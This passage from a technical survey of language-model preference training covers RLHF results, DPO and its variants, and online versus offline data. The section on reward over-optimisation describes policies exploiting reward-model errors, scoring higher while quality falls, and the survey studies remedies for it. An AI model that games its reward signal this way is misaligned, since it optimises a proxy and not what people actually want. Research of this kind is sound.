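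Part of the gain comes from length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length accounts for about a third of the gap between the policy trained with human feedback and the SFT model. After correcting for length, people still preferred the human-feedback policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Training that policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

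Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the result in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilding the pipeline with openly available Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, quality again improved with model size, and their two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, which suggests that PPO is fiddly to reproduce.

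Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. On tasks that supplied a text to work from, 21% of InstructGPT answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3 answers.

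These comparisons combine the effects of SFT and preference training. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better test of preference training, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 73.4% of the time. These labellers came from the pool that supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none showed similar preferences.

### When the score rises and quality falls

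A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues saw it when they trained summarisation policies with different KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's predicted preference stayed high. At the weakest penalties, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked least.

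Measuring the whole curve with human judges would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

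They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The gold score followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- PPO: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For PPO, the formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

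Noise explains part of the effect. If the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, selecting the highest-scoring answers also favors answers whose errors raise their scores. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in proxy score is, on average, a gain in true quality. In that case true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score. The measured gold scores fall, so there must be another cause as well. A likely one is that the policy starts producing kinds of answers that the reward model was not trained on.

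*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that overoptimization still occurs when policies are trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The PPO formula also fitted the win rates of these policies.

### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to stop training early, but the proxy score is still rising when quality starts to fall. Finding the peak in quality therefore requires fresh human judgements or some other independent test.

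The KL penalty, which is meant to reduce this problem, worked no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than policies trained without it, but the same gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful for controlling how far the policy moves, but does not improve the gold score at a given distance.

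Larger proxy reward models reached higher peak gold scores. So did proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, while four times as much data gave a much higher score. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimise more.

Aouad and colleagues work out how far a given amount of data can take a policy. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that developers allow. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

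√(min(K, log M))

Allowing more divergence than about log M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the useful divergence but raises the best gain by only about 41%.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula remains uncertain. A square root of M (80.3%) and a straight line (57.1%) fitted much worse, so the returns to more data clearly diminish fast. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples, and they leave tests with human labels and policy training for later work.

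Developers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, which corrects it on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Both OpenAI teams describe their pipelines as repeating this process, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from SFT models.

Another option is to train several reward models and give a high reward only where they agree, on the theory that they will make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite these ensembles, and methods that lower uncertain scores, as partial remedies. A paper they cite, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

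### Rufus-Air

In Rufus-Air, a model Amazon described in 2026, only the last of eight training stages used a preference reward model. Chang and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. They began with SFT, followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. In the last stage, they used GRPO to train against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the open Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

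The team put this stage last to limit over-optimisation. Tests and other programmatic checks are harder to exploit than a learned score, so the stages that rely on them run earlier, and the policy spends less time training against the weakest signal. This stage was also meant to address two problems left by the earlier ones. Answers had grown longer without becoming more useful, and nothing had checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content.

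The team tried several sets of prompts. Training on unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, made the model worse at coding and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model scored the answers inconsistently, and scientific reasoning got worse. Instruction-following and tool-use prompts failed because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met complex constraints. The team settled on 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts after removing examples with missing or broken answers, and did not use the dataset's answers or labels during training. They also reduced positive rewards for overlong answers.

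The final stage raised the model's win rate against an early GPT-4 from 83.1% to 89.1% on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard v2, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on its creative writing prompts. A language model judged the answers. The other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

The evidence comes from a single final run. Chang and colleagues also tracked the reward model's score on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the benchmark was not fully independent of development. In creative writing, Rufus-Air trailed the version of GLM-4.5-Air that the base model's developers had trained, which won 60.3% of its comparisons. The team had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

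## Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts the closed-form solution for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. The loss that normally trains a reward model can then train the policy directly.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the closed-form optimum solved for the reward, which is β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). Since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, Rafailov and colleagues subtract this expression for the rejected answer from the same expression for the chosen one:

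r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = β · log[π*(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] + β · log Z(x) − β · log[π*(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] − β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers to the prompt x, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the two log Z(x) terms cancel. This removes the only quantity that developers cannot compute. The terms cancel only if both answers are to the same prompt, because with different prompts the difference between two unknown constants would remain.

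The remaining quantity is the implicit reward, written h here:

h(y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

DPO puts the policy in training in place of the unknown optimum π* and minimises the negative log-probability of the label:

L_DPO = −log sigmoid(h(y_c) − h(y_r))

This is the reward-model loss with h in place of the score. In *Lecture 6*, on DPO, Lambert implements it in four lines of code. For each pair, the loss uses the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so software can compute its two log-probabilities once, before training. By the earlier memory estimate for 8-billion-parameter models, DPO needs about 144 gigabytes, half as much as PPO and slightly less than GRPO. It also generates no answers during training.

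### One pair worked through

Suppose that β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35. These values are ordinary, since a 50-token answer has a log-probability of −40 if its tokens have a typical probability of 45%.

| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Change from the reference model | h(y_c) − h(y_r) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
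| −40, −35 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| −40.5, −38.5 | −0.5, −3.5 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| −42, −45 | −2, −10 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

In the second row, the log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen by 0.5 and that of the rejected answer by 3.5. The difference is 3, which β scales to 0.3, giving a loss of −log sigmoid(0.3) = 0.554. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, the logarithm of 2, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as it does here, provided the log-probability of the rejected answer falls by more.

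### The gradient and the role of beta

The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β · w · [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)], where w = sigmoid(h(y_r) − h(y_c))

A training step moves the model's parameters against this gradient. The bracket combines an ordinary SFT update on the chosen answer with a reversed one on the rejected answer. The weight w works as it does in reward-model training, with implicit rewards in place of scores. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.43 and then 0.31 for the pair above. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight can make the model degenerate.

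A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model because the policy needs to move less to fit a given preference. If people prefer the chosen answer 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and the difference between the two log-ratios must reach 1/β. When β is 0.1, the difference is 10, so the odds between the two answers change by a factor of about 22,000. When β is 0.5, the difference is 2 and the factor is 7.4.

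DPO controls the policy's distance from the reference model less directly than PPO does. PPO applies the KL penalty to each new answer the policy generates, while DPO evaluates the policy only on stored answers. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the DPO loss enforces the KL constraint only at its optimum. Lambert calls the final distance static, since the dataset and β determine it in advance.

### The first results

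Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the result shows only that DPO optimised it better than these PPO implementations did.

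When GPT-4 compared a 6-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, it chose the model's about 61% of the time after DPO training and 57% after PPO. In a direct comparison of the two methods, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, so DPO's advantage over PPO was modest and depended on the judge.

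### A common formula for the variants

Many researchers have since changed the loss. Raheja and Pochhi's 2026 survey sorts the resulting methods by how they model preferences, how they keep the policy near a reference, and where the answers come from. It also gives a general loss, the average of Ψ(z), where z = h(y_c) − h(y_r) and Ψ is a convex function. Setting Ψ(z) to −log sigmoid(z) gives DPO, and (z − 1)² gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Setting it to max(0, 1 − z) gives SLiC-HF, in which a pair adds nothing to the loss once z reaches 1.

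The survey says this formula also covers KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO, but it derives only the three cases above. The formula needs a pair of answers and a reference model. KTO does not need pairs, SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, and GRPO learns from the rewards of newly sampled answers. The survey classifies these four methods in a useful way, but it does not give one formula that covers them.

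### IPO: near-certain preferences

If everyone prefers one answer to the other, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever β is. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite, so the result depends on when it stops as well as on β.

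IPO replaces the open-ended loss with a finite target. Let d be the difference between the two log-ratios, before multiplying by β. Then

L_IPO = (d − 1/(2β))²

When β is 0.1, the target is 5. In the three rows of the table above, d is 0, 3 and 8, so the IPO losses are 25, 4 and 9. The DPO loss is lowest in the last row, whereas IPO penalises that row for overshooting the target.

When the labels for a pair conflict, IPO's optimal d is smaller. It is 2.5 if 75% of raters choose one answer and 4.9 if 99% do. With the same β, DPO's optimal values are 11 and 46.

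Lambert gives this form, as do Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Raheja and Pochhi's version has a target of 1/β, twice as large, so a β tuned for one version does not carry over to the other.

### KTO: labels on single answers

Users of a deployed product often rate one answer as good or bad without seeing an alternative. DPO cannot use such a rating, because it has no second answer to subtract. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) can. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, give its loss as

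- for a good answer: λ_D · [1 − sigmoid(h(y) − z)]
- for a bad answer: λ_U · [1 − sigmoid(z − h(y))]

Here z, estimated from each batch, is a baseline for how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The constants λ_D and λ_U let developers correct for a large imbalance between the two kinds of rating.

KTO also treats difficult examples differently from DPO. Its updates are largest for answers whose implicit reward is close to the baseline, and they shrink to about 7% of that size when the reward is 4 above or below it. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit rewards order wrongly. KTO should therefore be less sensitive to bad labels, but it may also learn less from correct labels on hard cases.

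### SimPO: no reference model, and a correction for length

DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, so a long answer can gain a large implicit reward from small changes to many tokens. A gain of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens but only 0.5 over 50. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer, Raheja and Pochhi note, the gradient encourages longer answers. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model, which saves memory and computation:

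L_SimPO = −log sigmoid(β · log π(y_c | x) / |y_c| − β · log π(y_r | x) / |y_r| − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer in the worked example has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 35, their average log-probabilities per token are −0.8 and −1.0. SimPO therefore gives the chosen answer the higher score, even though its total log-probability is lower. With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, the loss is 0.744.

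This loss does not tie the policy to its starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments suggest that a reference model is most useful after a weak SFT stage. When they used only 1% to 5% of their SFT data, DPO and IPO, which use a reference model, did better than the other methods.

### ORPO: imitation and preferences in one loss

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss for Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) as an SFT term plus a preference term:

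L_ORPO = −log p(y_c) − λ · log sigmoid(log odds(y_c) − log odds(y_r)), where odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

In the version that Gorbatovski and colleagues use, p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the answers above, p is 0.45 and 0.37, and the odds are 0.82 and 0.58. The preference term has weight λ. Like SimPO, ORPO has no reference model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues show algebraically that ORPO's preference term already contains −log p(y_c), which makes the separate SFT term partly redundant. They also found that combining the two terms in one loss made the model worse than training in two stages. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the original one-stage ORPO had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for answer length. SFT followed by training on the preference term alone reached 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

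### What comparisons with equal tuning found

A new method often looks better because its developers tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave each method the same SFT starting point and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They also added a β to ORPO. They did not test KTO.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all five methods, including KTO, as baselines for their own method. The table shows win rates in percent. The results in the two Arena-Hard columns come from different starting models, so win rates can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

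| Method | Gorbatovski and colleagues: Reddit summaries, 3B model | Gorbatovski and colleagues: Arena-Hard, 8B model | Yang and colleagues: Arena-Hard, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.6 | 2.6 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 28.9 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 26.9 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 | 21.7 |
| KTO | not tested | not tested | 23.1 |

With equal tuning, the four methods are nearly tied on summaries. On Arena-Hard they differ by 2.5 points, with error margins of about 2 points on each score. Each method improves the starting model by more than 16 points. The ranking also changes with the model and the benchmark. On Mistral 7B, SimPO did best on Arena-Hard and IPO did best on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. ORPO did well in the second-to-last column but scored low in the last, which suggests that the training setup strongly affects the results.

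These results do not support Raheja and Pochhi's statement that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO, or their advice to use it by default. Their table shows SimPO 6.4 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but does not link the scores to particular experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues slightly overstate the opposite case when they write that every method is similar to or worse than DPO after tuning, since SimPO and ORPO score somewhat higher than DPO in their own results.

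They did find one consistent difference, between methods that train on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores and methods that push the first score up and the second down separately, regardless of the gap. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four methods that ignore the gap scored 13.5 to 17.3 on Arena-Hard, below all four that train on it. If the type of method made no difference, these four would all rank lowest with a probability of 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The difference was unclear on the 3-billion-parameter model.

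The researchers suggest that the separate methods waste capacity by shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their order. KTO also scores answers separately, so it might have the same weakness. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, KTO scored 17.4% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. But that experiment used paired data, so it did not test KTO on the single ratings it was designed for.

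### When DPO and reward-model training share an optimum

The derivation implies that DPO reaches the same policy as training a reward model and then optimising against it. Rafailov and colleagues prove the central step, that implicit rewards can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. Subtracting β · log Z(x) from a reward is one such shift, and it gives the implicit reward of the optimal policy. In the earlier example with three answers and β at 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the logarithms of the ratios of optimal to reference probabilities.

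For the two methods to arrive at the same policy, several conditions must hold:

- Both use the same pairs, β and reference model, and the reference model gives every answer some probability.
- The comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt, directly or through other answers, and the labels are not unanimous. Otherwise the data do not determine a single finite set of rewards.
- The reward model can represent the rewards that best fit the data, and the policy can represent the resulting optimum.
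- Both training processes find their optimum.

The methods can produce the same policy even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, since both would fit the same wrong model. That policy would then poorly reflect what people prefer.

The third condition is the most doubtful. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so it cannot set each probability independently. DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

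They illustrate the problem with three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A in 73% of them, and DPO fits this rate by setting θ close to 1/β. With β at 1, A gets 67% and C 24%, while B, the best answer, becomes the least likely at 9%. The average reward falls to 1.85. Optimising against the correct rewards would put θ near −1, which gives B 67% and raises the average reward to 2.42. A reward model could learn those rewards from the same data if it included enough comparisons with B.

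The example shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common, since a real model has billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to fit rewards the policy cannot express. They report that AuxDPO consistently matched held-out preferences better than DPO.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that either DPO or training a reward model first can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent what it needs to. It also constructs a case with a sparse true reward in which training a reward model first takes far fewer samples than DPO.

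### A disputed condition

Yang and colleagues claim that the equivalence has another condition. In their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair.

In the worked example, the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 5 lower than for the rejected one. The optimum changes this difference by the reward gap divided by β, so the chosen answer becomes the more likely one only if the gap is above 0.5, meaning people prefer it more than 62% of the time. If they prefer it 57% of the time, the gap is 0.3, and the chosen answer's log-probability is still 2 lower at the optimum, as in the second row of the table.

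But DPO has the same optimum in this case. Its expected loss is lowest when h(y_c) − h(y_r) equals the reward gap of 0.3, which also leaves the chosen answer behind the rejected one by 2. Yang and colleagues' own formula for the RLHF optimum gives this result. The two methods therefore share an optimum on the pairs that their condition identifies, and that optimum contradicts the label because the KL penalty outweighs a weak preference.

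They also argue that DPO can get stuck before it reverses the reference model's preference, because the gradient shrinks. This effect is small for the pair above. The weight w starts at 0.5 and is still 0.38 when the two answers are equally likely. If the reference model had favoured the rejected answer by 50 instead of 5, w would fall to 0.007 by that point. The argument is stronger for long answers, where gaps that large are more plausible.

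### Checking two proposals from 2026

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, makes DPO demand a larger lead for the chosen answer. It subtracts a margin from h(y_c) − h(y_r):

γ · [1/π_ref(y_c | x) + 1/π_ref(y_r | x)]

Taken literally, this margin is impractical for whole answers. The bracket is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the worked pair and grows exponentially with answer length. An implementation would need some rescaling, such as using per-token probabilities.

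The method scored 32.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.0 for SimPO and 28.9 for DPO. Its 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, it led SimPO by 0.7 points and DPO by 1.5. These results are promising, but the comparison covers one model and one preference dataset.

Proximal Preference Optimization (P²O) is meant to let developers reuse the same pairs many times without the policy drifting too far. Liu and colleagues multiply each implicit reward by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of the round. They clip this ratio, as PPO does, and add a KL penalty. A second version, PKTO, applies the same idea to KTO.

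In the paper's own results on Orca, a dataset focused on reasoning, P²O did worse than both DPO and PKTO on two models. This contradicts the paper's claim that P²O and PKTO consistently take the top two places across nine combinations of model and dataset. A 355-million-parameter model trained with P²O gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in 63% of test pairs, compared with 77% for DPO and 80% for PKTO. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 73% for P²O and 80% for both DPO and PKTO.

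Each experiment used only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs. With 100 test pairs, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than many of the reported differences. The tests also did not measure the quality of answers written by the trained models.

The evidence on stability is mixed. In one test on the smallest model, PKTO ended with a KL divergence per token of 0.41 and P²O with 0.87, compared with 1.13 for DPO. But raising the number of updates per batch from three to five made P²O's accuracy collapse and its KL divergence exceed 60, so reusing a batch is safe only within narrow limits. The proof that P²O includes DPO as a special case is also flawed. Under the paper's stated conditions, the algebra produces a different loss, and the proof recovers DPO only by assuming that the probability ratios stay close to 1.

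## Training on stored answers or on the model's own new answers

The DPO loss works on any pair of answers, whatever their source, while PPO and GRPO train on answers the policy has just generated. Comparing DPO with PPO therefore usually changes the data as well as the loss. Online versions of DPO sample new answers during training, which lets researchers vary the data and the loss separately.

### From a fixed dataset to fresh samples

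Answers are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if they came from a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this distinction from the one between offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, and online training, which keeps collecting data. A fixed dataset can contain the model's own answers, but they become off-policy as its weights change.

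*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) describes the range from stored to new answers using s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. With a fixed dataset, s is infinite. In iterative DPO, developers train on the whole dataset, use the resulting model to write new answers, have them judged, and repeat. In fully online training, s is 1.

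In online DPO, as *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes it, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the pair goes into the ordinary DPO loss. The judge is usually a reward model or a program, since people cannot label answers quickly enough. Pan and colleagues describe a compromise that needs less computation, in which one batch of answers is sampled from the policy before training and mixed with stored pairs.

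Developers who train in repeated rounds must also choose which reference model to use. If each round takes the latest policy as its reference, the optimal policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref · exp(K · r/β), as if they had divided β by K. In the earlier example with three answers, two such rounds with β at 1 would give the best answer a probability of 80% instead of 53%. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the original reference for this reason. But Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on mathematics was more likely to collapse into very short answers when they kept the reference fixed.

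### Answers outside the data

The main theoretical argument for fresh samples concerns coverage, which is how well the data represents the answers that a trained policy might give. In the earlier worked pair, log-probabilities of −60.5 and −58.5 would give the same DPO loss as −40.5 and −38.5, because the gap is 2 in both cases. If training moved the pair from the higher values to the lower ones, the probability that both answers lost would go to other answers, and the loss for that pair doesn't determine which ones.

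*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with three possible answers, A, B and C, of which the reference model can produce only A and B. Suppose DPO learns almost perfect rewards for A and B, each just 0.05 too low. With β at 0.1, each answer gets e^(−0.5), or 61%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 39% of the probability goes to C, which appears in no preference pair and may be nonsense. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

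Reinforcement learning guards against this because a policy that favoured C would soon sample it, and the reward model's score and the KL penalty would then apply to it. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Reinforcement learning therefore requires the reference model to cover only policies within that distance, while the guarantee for DPO requires it to cover every possible policy.

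A real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence is always finite. But if the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −40, a policy that always gives that answer makes it about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely, which leaves DPO's guarantee with no practical value. The bound for reinforcement learning can also be very loose. The proof therefore shows that DPO lacks a guarantee but doesn't show how often DPO fails. Song and colleagues give an example in which shared weights can help DPO make the best answer more likely, even though no pair contains it.

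Fresh samples can also make the comparisons more informative. If the starting model rarely writes good answers, few of its pairs contain one. After an update the policy writes them more often, so the next batch has more to teach. Kim and colleagues analyse this for a simplified policy with accurate labels. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the target, R limit how far away the target's parameters are, and ε be the error that developers will accept. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms, the worst case requires

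- C/ε² comparisons with a fixed dataset from the starting model
- the larger of C · log(R/ε) and R²/ε² with on-policy sampling

If C is 20,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that means about 2 million comparisons for the fixed dataset and 92,000 for on-policy sampling.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a narrow task. With a low β, offline DPO had serious trouble keeping to the required output format. GRPO avoided this problem, but its training also explicitly penalized every format error, so sampling new answers was not the only difference between the two methods.

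### Refreshing the answers with the same loss

Two 2024 papers, Xu and colleagues' *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and Ivison and colleagues' *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared DPO with PPO. According to Song and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that online PPO did better than offline DPO. Such a result could come from the loss, from PPO's training on new answers, or from the labels, because a reward model scores PPO's new answers while DPO uses the labels in the dataset.

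Lanchantin and colleagues separated these factors better. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several refresh rates. For the offline run, they used answers from the starting model. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the answers to chat prompts. The table gives accuracy on Math500 and GPT-4o's judgements on the two chat benchmarks, in percent.

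| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

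Refreshing the answers clearly improved results on all three tests. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On chat, training with that interval was too unstable to use, and refreshing every 10 updates gave a lower Arena-Hard score than refreshing after every update. Some of the chat gain may come from exploiting the reward model, which scored longer answers higher. The team partly countered this by correcting for length when choosing which version of each model to test.

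Kim and colleagues found a smaller effect with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO, and to 45.4% after three rounds with new answers. Off-policy training therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from training with new answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the off-policy model scored higher, 57.2 against 55.5. In a separate summarisation experiment, repeated training on the first round's pairs stopped helping after one pass, while training on new pairs continued to improve the model.

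### When other models' answers work better

A weak model may gain little from training on its own answers, because few of them are good. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested this with DPO by comparing UltraFeedback's stored answers, written by many models, with new answers sampled from the model being trained. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

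| Model | Before | After training on stored answers | After training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on stored answers | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Zephyr gained more from stored answers at first and more from its own answers later. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback answers. Training on the Llama answers in the first round raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.5%. Training on the UltraFeedback answers first and the Llama answers second raised it to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% when both rounds used the UltraFeedback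 answers.

The team also proposes a test that takes little compute. The judge compares the model's own answers with the stored ones, and the model then trains on whichever win more often. Llama's own answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the first-round results. (The paper's printed formula gives the opposite share, but its algorithm and conclusions fit this reading.) The test failed once, when Zephyr's answers won 58% of the comparisons after a round of training on its own answers, but the model still gained more from the stored ones.

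*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) found a similar limit for GRPO. The task was to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what the model had memorised. The models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) rarely sampled the text's answer, so GRPO had little to reward and produced small gains. DPO's stored pairs contained that answer, and DPO brought the models close to a perfect score on questions like those in its training data.

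### Comparing the losses

Lanchantin and colleagues trained models with online DPO and GRPO, using fresh answers and the same scorer for both, and found neither method clearly better. GRPO scored 0.6 points lower than online DPO on Math500 and 3.7 lower on AlpacaEval 2, but 3.9 higher on Arena-Hard. GRPO learned from a whole group of answers, while DPO used only one pair. But training DPO on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect answer made no substantial difference on mathematics, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to DPO.

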